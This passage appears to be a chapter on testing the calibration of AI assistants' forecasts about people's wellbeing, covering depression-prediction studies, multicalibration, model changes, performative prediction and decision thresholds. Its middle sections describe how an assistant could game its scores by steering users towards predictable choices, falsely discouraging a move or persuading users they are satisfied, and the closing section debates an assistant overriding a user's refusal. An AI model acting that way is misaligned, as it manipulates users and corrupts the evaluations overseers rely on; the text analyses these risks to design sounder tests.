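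*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) also measured surrogates' confidence. Confidence had a correlation of only 0.18 with one measure of accuracy, which compared how the surrogate and the other person sorted a set of statements. On the other measures, the 84 more confident surrogates did no better than the 96 less confident ones. These results give doctors little reason to trust a surrogate more for sounding confident. Because confidence was a questionnaire score rather than a probability, the study tested whether confident surrogates were more often right, not whether they were calibrated.

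### Confidence about depression

The closest thing to a calibration test of a model's judgments about wellbeing comes from psychiatry. For *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) recorded 3,699 people in South Korea describing a happy memory and a painful one. The participants also completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question form that scores symptoms of depression from 0 to 27. The researchers trained several language models to predict the score from a transcript. In their main analysis of confidence, they counted a score of 5 or more as depression.

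The researchers compared three ways of measuring the model's confidence. In the first, the model stated its certainty as a percentage. The second used the token probabilities of the answers "0" for normal and "1" for depression. The third used the token probabilities of all 28 possible scores and added up those from 5 to 27. If that total is 80%, the model gives the person an 80% chance of depression.

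Adding up the scores worked best, followed by the second method and then stated confidence. The model's performance fell as the researchers kept only the cases with higher stated confidence. These results fit Kumaran's finding that token probabilities often separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, though the model in this study was specially trained for a single task.

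Moon and colleagues call the resulting confidence scores calibrated. Their main evidence is that accuracy rises with confidence, from 72.8% for all 740 people in the test to 92.9% for the 11.5% with the highest confidence scores. This shows that the scores are informative, but they could still overstate the model's accuracy at every level of confidence.

Their figures allow a rough check. The confidence score is 2 × |P − 0.5|, where P is the probability of depression, so a score of 0.95 means the model gives its answer a probability of 97.5%. Subtracting the results at one cut-off from those at the next gives three separate groups:

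| Model's probability for its answer | People | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 239 | 58% |
| 75% to 97.5% | 416 | 77% |
| 97.5% or more | 85 | 93% |

The model was probably overconfident. If it were well calibrated, it should have made about two mistakes at most in the top group, but it made six, which would happen by luck only about 2% of the time. In the middle group, its accuracy was close to the bottom of the range. A proper test would require the average probability in each group, which the published accuracy figures don't include.

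Faulty labels could also explain the top group's result. If the PHQ-9 put just 5% of people on the wrong side of the cut-off, predictions made with a perfectly calibrated 97.5% confidence would match the labels about 93% of the time (0.975 × 0.9 + 0.05). Some people underreport their symptoms, and others have physical complaints that raise their score.

Two psychiatrists read the transcripts for 16 confident answers that were counted as mistakes because they disagreed with a questionnaire. The answers came from a version of the model that also explained its reasoning. Both psychiatrists sided with the model in 12 cases and disagreed with each other in the other four. This suggests that the model was right in some of the cases counted as mistakes. However, the psychiatrists didn't review any answers counted as correct, and they might have judged some of those to be wrong, so the review can't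 show how accurate the model was.

The psychiatrists' comments also point to overconfidence that better labels wouldn't fix. In several of the 12 cases, they agreed with the model's answer but thought it should have been less confident, because the person had said little about their current mood. One participant had talked about a son who had died. The model gave heavy weight to the distressing words, but parents would use such words about a dead child whether or not they were depressed that week.

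Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, used a language model to identify signs of depression in interviews and a regression to turn those signs into a score. Their predictions were off by an average of 2.91 points on a similar questionnaire. Like the errors in the life satisfaction studies, this figure measures only accuracy. A clinician deciding whether to call a patient back would also need to know how likely a much larger error is.

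## Deciding how far to rely on a calibrated AI

A user whose assistant has passed a calibration test still has to decide what to do when she doesn't believe one of its claims. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 claims about what will be good for people, and 900 turn out to be right. The tester then splits the claims by whether the person agreed with the assistant beforehand.

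| | Claims | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person agreed | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Person disagreed | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is right less than half the time when it contradicts someone. If every claim is a yes or no, the person was right in the other 55 disagreements. People who trusted their own judgment would have been right 910 times, slightly more often than the assistant.

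Advice changes what people do mostly when they initially disagree with it. If the pharmacist already wants to take the job, "90%" only confirms her plan. If she means to stay at the hospital, the relevant number is 45%, which the overall result doesn't show. This could easily happen, because people who disagree with the AI often know something they didn't tell it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that perfectly calibrated confidence can mislead anyone who trusts higher numbers more. For example, suppose moves that an assistant rates at 80% go well for 90% of keen users but only 50% of doubtful ones, while moves it rates at 60% go well for 55% of keen users and 65% of doubtful ones. If keen users make up three-quarters of the people told "80%" and half of those told "60%", the assistant is calibrated at both levels.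 Yet a doubtful user should trust "60%" more than "80%", which she would be very unlikely to guess. In a card-guessing experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) found that people leaned further towards an answer when the AI was more confident in it.

As a remedy, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. In the table, the assistant would then say "95%" to people who agree and "45%" to people who don't, so it would no longer contradict the second group. It would first have to ask people what they think before giving its own figure.

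### Sampling the disagreements

The tester should record each person's view before the assistant speaks, because people may adopt its view and later remember it as their own.

Disagreements are rare in this example, so a random sample would contain few of them. If 10,000 people hear "90%", about 1,000 will disagree. With money for 2,000 follow-up surveys, a simple random sample would include about 200 disagreements, and the standard error of the share right among them would be 3.5 percentage points. If the tester instead surveys all 1,000 people who disagreed and a random 1,000 of the 9,000 who agreed, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. To calculate the overall share right, the tester then counts each surveyed person who agreed nine times.

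People who disagree with an assistant's advice often ignore it, so the claim behind the advice goes untested. Those who follow it anyway were probably less sure of their own view. Asking both the assistant and the person how likely an outcome is under each option helps, because whichever option the person takes will test one prediction from each of them. Learning what would have happened under the rejected option still requires a randomised comparison between groups.

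When the assistant and a person disagree about how she currently feels, deciding who is right takes evidence besides her own answer. If the assistant says she is unhappy and she says she isn't, a test that uses her answer as the measure of her welfare marks the assistant wrong even if it is right.

### Calibration within groups

A tester can split the claims in many other ways, such as by age or by country, where language models have made consistent errors in predicting life satisfaction. Checking one characteristic at a time isn't enough. Suppose an assistant says "70%" to 400 people who are about to move, 100 in each cell of this table.

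| Share better off | Moving alone | Moving with family | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 55 or over | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The assistant is calibrated for each age group and for each type of household, but it is off by 10 points for every combination of the two.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to deal with this. A forecaster is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated, within a chosen tolerance, in each group. The groups can overlap, so the collection can include people over 55, people moving alone, and people over 55 who are moving alone. A standard method is to find the group with the largest error, correct the forecasts for that group, and repeat until every error is within the tolerance.

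In the basic analysis by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the number of outcomes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups on the list, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles it. However, the number rises steeply as the smallest group shrinks. They also show that the corrections needn't make the forecasts less accurate overall.

Multicalibration still doesn't guarantee anything for the pharmacist herself. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that protecting every possible group would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample can't provide. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only groups that someone listed in advance or that the search for errors caught. If nobody listed people who would be leaving a sick parent behind, and the search missed them, the assistant could be badly wrong about them and still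 pass the test.

Two multicalibrated assistants can also disagree about the same person. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that models can fit the data equally well across many groups while differing widely on individuals. One assistant might give the pharmacist an 80% chance of being satisfied and the other 50%. She can take the job only once, so her outcome can't show which assistant was right.

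Using fewer facts about the pharmacist makes a forecast easier to check but less specific to her. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes this as sacrificing incisiveness for robustness. A tester can find thousands of people of her age and occupation, but hardly anyone whose marriage, manager and friends are also like hers.

### A small medical example

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) gives a small example of good overall results obscuring a failure in one area. In 135 trials (45 invented patient descriptions, each with three versions of the prompt), GPT-4.1 nano had to decide whether the patient's memory problems came from an Alzheimer-type disorder or from depression.

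In the 108 trials that had a correct answer, the model was right 101 times (94%) and its average confidence was 78%, so it was underconfident overall. Five of its seven errors were in nine trials where moderate signs of an Alzheimer-type disorder appeared alongside signs of depression. It was right in four of these (44%), with an average confidence of 73%.

The nine trials were three patients with three prompts each, so we can learn little from them about the true error rate. The model's response to different kinds of uncertainty may be more informative. Leaving out information lowered its confidence by about 5 points, but adding conflicting evidence didn't lower it noticeably. A user's disagreement is also conflicting evidence, so a similar model might not become less confident when a user disagrees with it.

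### New kinds of cases and newer models

An assistant can become miscalibrated even if it doesn't change. Suppose its 80% claims are right 90% of the time for people offered a promotion and 60% of the time for people changing careers. If two-thirds of the people in the test had been offered promotions and the rest were changing careers, its 80% claims were right 80% of the time overall. If a recession then reverses those proportions, they will be right only 70% of the time.

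A tester who recorded the type of each case could have predicted that drop by reweighting the old results. Reweighting doesn't work for kinds of cases missing from the test, such as people whose whole profession has disappeared. It also doesn't work if the recession makes promotions turn out worse than before. A developer could reasonably treat the assistant as untested in both situations.

Results may not carry over to a newer model either. In Nazzal's study, GPT-5.5 got all 108 answers right with an average confidence of 79%, so it was underconfident by 21 points, compared with 15 for GPT-4.1 nano. A correction fitted to GPT-4.1 nano would have been too small for GPT-5.5. GPT-5 nano, which is also newer than GPT-4.1 nano, was right only 71% of the time, and its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Cruz and colleagues found at least one well-calibrated model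 for each of their five census tasks, but which model it was varied by task.

Before switching models, a developer can run the old and new ones on the same recent cases. If no probability changes by more than 2 points, the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims can grow by at most 2 points on those cases. If the probabilities differ a lot, the old model's calibration record is a poor guide to the new model's calibration, and the new model needs its own test.

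### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike the weather, people respond to forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on this problem, uses the term performative prediction for cases where a prediction can change reality, including the outcome it was meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the examples of content recommendations, which can be self-fulfilling, and traffic forecasts, which can be self-defeating when drivers choose another road.

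*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) offers a simple formula for the self-fulfilling kind:

new chance = α × forecast + (1 − α) × old chance,

where α is the strength of the influence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the pharmacist has a 50% chance of enjoying the new job if she hears no forecast. If the assistant says "90%" and α is 0.5, her encouragement raises the chance to 70%. Across many people like her, the assistant would look overconfident by 20 points instead of 40. With α equal to 1, every forecast would come true at the stated rate, and no calibration test could find an error.

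The Brier score no longer rewards honesty in this situation. If the old chance is 60% and α is 0.5, an honest "60%" has an expected score of 0.24. Saying "100%" raises the real chance to 80% and gives a better expected score, 0.20, even though the forecast is 20 points too high.

An assistant can also improve its score by steering people towards predictable lives. Suppose the pharmacist has a 5% chance of rating her life 7 or more if she stays and a 60% chance if she moves. The expected Brier score of an honest forecast is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 if she stays and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if she moves. An assistant trained to get low scores would therefore benefit if she stayed, although she would probably be less satisfied with her life. It could discourage her from moving by falsely saying she has no chance of being satisfied in the new job. If she then stayed, that forecast would never be scored,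 because she would never take the job.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) analyse both problems in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A separate forecast for each option helps if forecasts affect people only through the option they choose, because the chance of success under each option then doesn't depend on what the assistant says. The usual scoring rules can still reward steering, but Boeken and colleagues show that a suitable combination of a proper score and a reward for good outcomes can fix this. For wellbeing, though, the reward would probably depend on what people report, which would give the assistant a reason to persuade them that they are satisfied.

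A prediction model can cause harm and still appear to perform well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that decides to give radiotherapy only to cancer patients with the best predicted survival. For example, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones might survive six months with treatment. The hospital then stops treating the second group, whose tumours respond best to radiotherapy, and their survival falls to 20%. The model now separates the two groups better, even though its use has led to more deaths. A calibration check would detect the fall from 40% to 20%, but recalibrating the model to predict 20% would remove the error without undoing the harm.

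Good forecasts can fail the same check. If an assistant warns 100 people that they each have a 70% chance of being lonely after a move, and they respond by joining clubs and calling old friends, perhaps only 40 will be lonely. The forecast would then be off by 30 points because the warning helped people avoid loneliness. In a simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has made no difference to patients' outcomes.

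Even forecasts that are calibrated in every group can be poor. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that one can always find forecasts that influence people and are still multicalibrated (calibrated in every group), but they may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose that in every group, people who hear "90%" commit to a move and 90% of them do well, while people who hear "50%" hold back and 50% of them do well. An assistant that says "50%" to everyone is calibrated in every group, but if it had said "90%", 40 more people in every 100 would have done well.

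### Persuading people that they are satisfied

An assistant could also change someone's survey answer without changing their life. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which repeated exposure to flattering AI advice affected people's satisfaction with their social lives. An assistant that keeps telling the pharmacist how well her move has gone might raise her rating.

The best recent evidence on AI persuasion concerns politics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems shifted people's views on policy by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, compared with 7.3 for human persuaders, who included champion debaters. Five to ten months later, the effects had fallen to 1.9 points for AI and 0.4 for humans. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a chatbot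 that covertly argued against people's views for eight weeks shifted those views by 1 point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21.

People may be harder to persuade about their own lives than about economic policy, or easier if they want to believe that they chose well. If the results carry over, a survey is most likely to mislead when it is taken soon after the assistant has argued that the choice was right. Waiting several months would help, unless the assistant repeats the argument in the meantime.

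The most direct precaution is to score only forecasts that nobody saw. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed this to remove an AI's incentive to manipulate people through its answers. Testers can get such forecasts by showing the assistant's probability to only a random half of people, as in the earlier check on survey answers. Suppose the assistant forecasts an 80% chance that each person will be satisfied, and 78% of the people who saw this figure end up satisfied, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The assistant looks nearly calibrated among people who saw its forecast, but it was overconfident by 15 points about what would have happened without it.

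The withheld forecasts also must not affect the assistant's advice. If the assistant enthusiastically recommends the job to everyone and hides only the number, it can still influence both halves.

To keep the follow-up survey independent, someone other than the developer should choose whom to contact and ask the questions, and the assistant shouldn't be able to discuss the survey with users or remind them of its forecast. It also helps to collect evidence that is harder for the assistant to influence, such as whether a user is still in the same job and how often she sees friends.

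### How much confidence a decision needs

Even a trustworthy probability doesn't tell the pharmacist what to do, because that also depends on what she could gain or lose. Let G be the gain if a change turns out well and L the loss if it turns out badly, both compared with leaving things as they are. With probability p of success, the change has a positive expected value if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L).

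The table gives made-up gains and losses, in points of life satisfaction added up over the following years.

| Decision | Gain | Loss | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a choir | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Changing jobs in the same city | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Selling her flat and moving | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| Giving up a career she can't return to | 2 | 18 | 90% |

An option she can reverse needs less confidence because it limits the loss. Suppose she could take six months of unpaid leave and rent a flat near the new job. The extra cost reduces the gain to 1.5 points, but being able to return reduces the loss to 1. The confidence needed falls from 75% to 40%.

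| Chance of success | Expected value of selling and moving | Expected value of unpaid leave |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| 70% | −0.4 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 1.6 | 1.375 |

Selling right away is the better choice only when confidence is above about 91%. Overconfidence therefore does the most damage near the top of the scale, where it can lead someone to switch from a reversible choice to one she can't undo.

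The probability in these calculations should come from the assistant's record in cases like hers. If she doubts the move and the assistant says "90%", selling her flat seems to have an expected value of 1.2 points. But if the assistant is right in only 45% of its disagreements with users, the expected value is −2.4 points.

She can also allow for the chance that the record doesn't apply to her. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI's 90% is right for her, and a 30% chance that her situation is so unusual that the right figure is only 50%. Her overall probability is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%. That is barely enough to justify selling the flat, and unpaid leave is clearly better.

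An assistant that can act for a user, for example by accepting a job offer by email, should compare acting with asking her first. If asking lowers her satisfaction by 0.01 points and wrongly accepting the job lowers it by 6, the assistant should accept without asking only if (1 − p) × 6 is less than 0.01, where p is its confidence that accepting is right. This requires more than 99.8% confidence. For a calendar change that would lower her satisfaction by 0.05 points if wrong, anything above 80% is enough. These thresholds assume that she will give the right answer when asked.

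### When the person says no

The case is harder when she refuses and the evidence suggests she is making a mistake. Suppose an assistant gives the pharmacist an 80% chance of being satisfied if she moves and 40% if she stays. Large trials using withheld forecasts and independent follow-up have confirmed such figures for people who disagreed with the assistant, but she still wants to stay.

One view is that proven accuracy justifies deferring to the assistant. Among 1,000 people like her, about 800 would be satisfied if they all moved and 400 if they all stayed. That is a lot of satisfaction to give up so that people can follow their own predictions, which are often wrong, as they were for the widowed and newly married Germans described earlier. People already rely on doctors and pilots whose judgment they can't check, and an assistant with a better record seems to deserve at least as much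 trust. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 62% of people with problems they rated as very severe said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, even though they had no such record to go on.

The opposing view is that a person's authority over her life doesn't depend on how well she predicts it. A friend who for 20 years has guessed better than the pharmacist which jobs she would enjoy still has no right to resign on her behalf. The pharmacist may also have reasons unrelated to her own satisfaction, such as wanting to look after her father. In that case she could accept both of the assistant's figures and still refuse without making a mistake. And if choosing for oneself is part of a good life, being moved against her will would harm her in a way that a satisfaction survey might not measure.

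Defenders of deference can reply that we sometimes override people, as when someone grabs a stranger who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. But the stranger doesn't know about the danger, would almost certainly want to be stopped, and may not have time to listen to a warning. The assistant can tell the pharmacist what it expects and why. If she understands and still says no, the comparison doesn't support overriding her.

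Much of the dispute is about why people have authority over their own lives. If they have it only because they usually know best what is good for them, then each improvement in the assistant's record weakens their claim, and calibration tests can be relevant evidence. If they have it because their lives are their own, those tests are irrelevant, since even a perfect record would leave their claim intact.

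The pharmacist can also choose to defer. She might let the assistant pick her training courses and ask it to argue with her about jobs, and withdraw either permission whenever she likes. The assistant's record is a good reason for her to do this, and for the assistant to tell her plainly when it disagrees. But accuracy alone doesn't justify acting over her refusal, which needs a further moral argument. If assistants routinely overrode people who disagreed, testers would also no longer see how those people's own choices turned out, and could miss the point at which the people had become right more often than the assistant.
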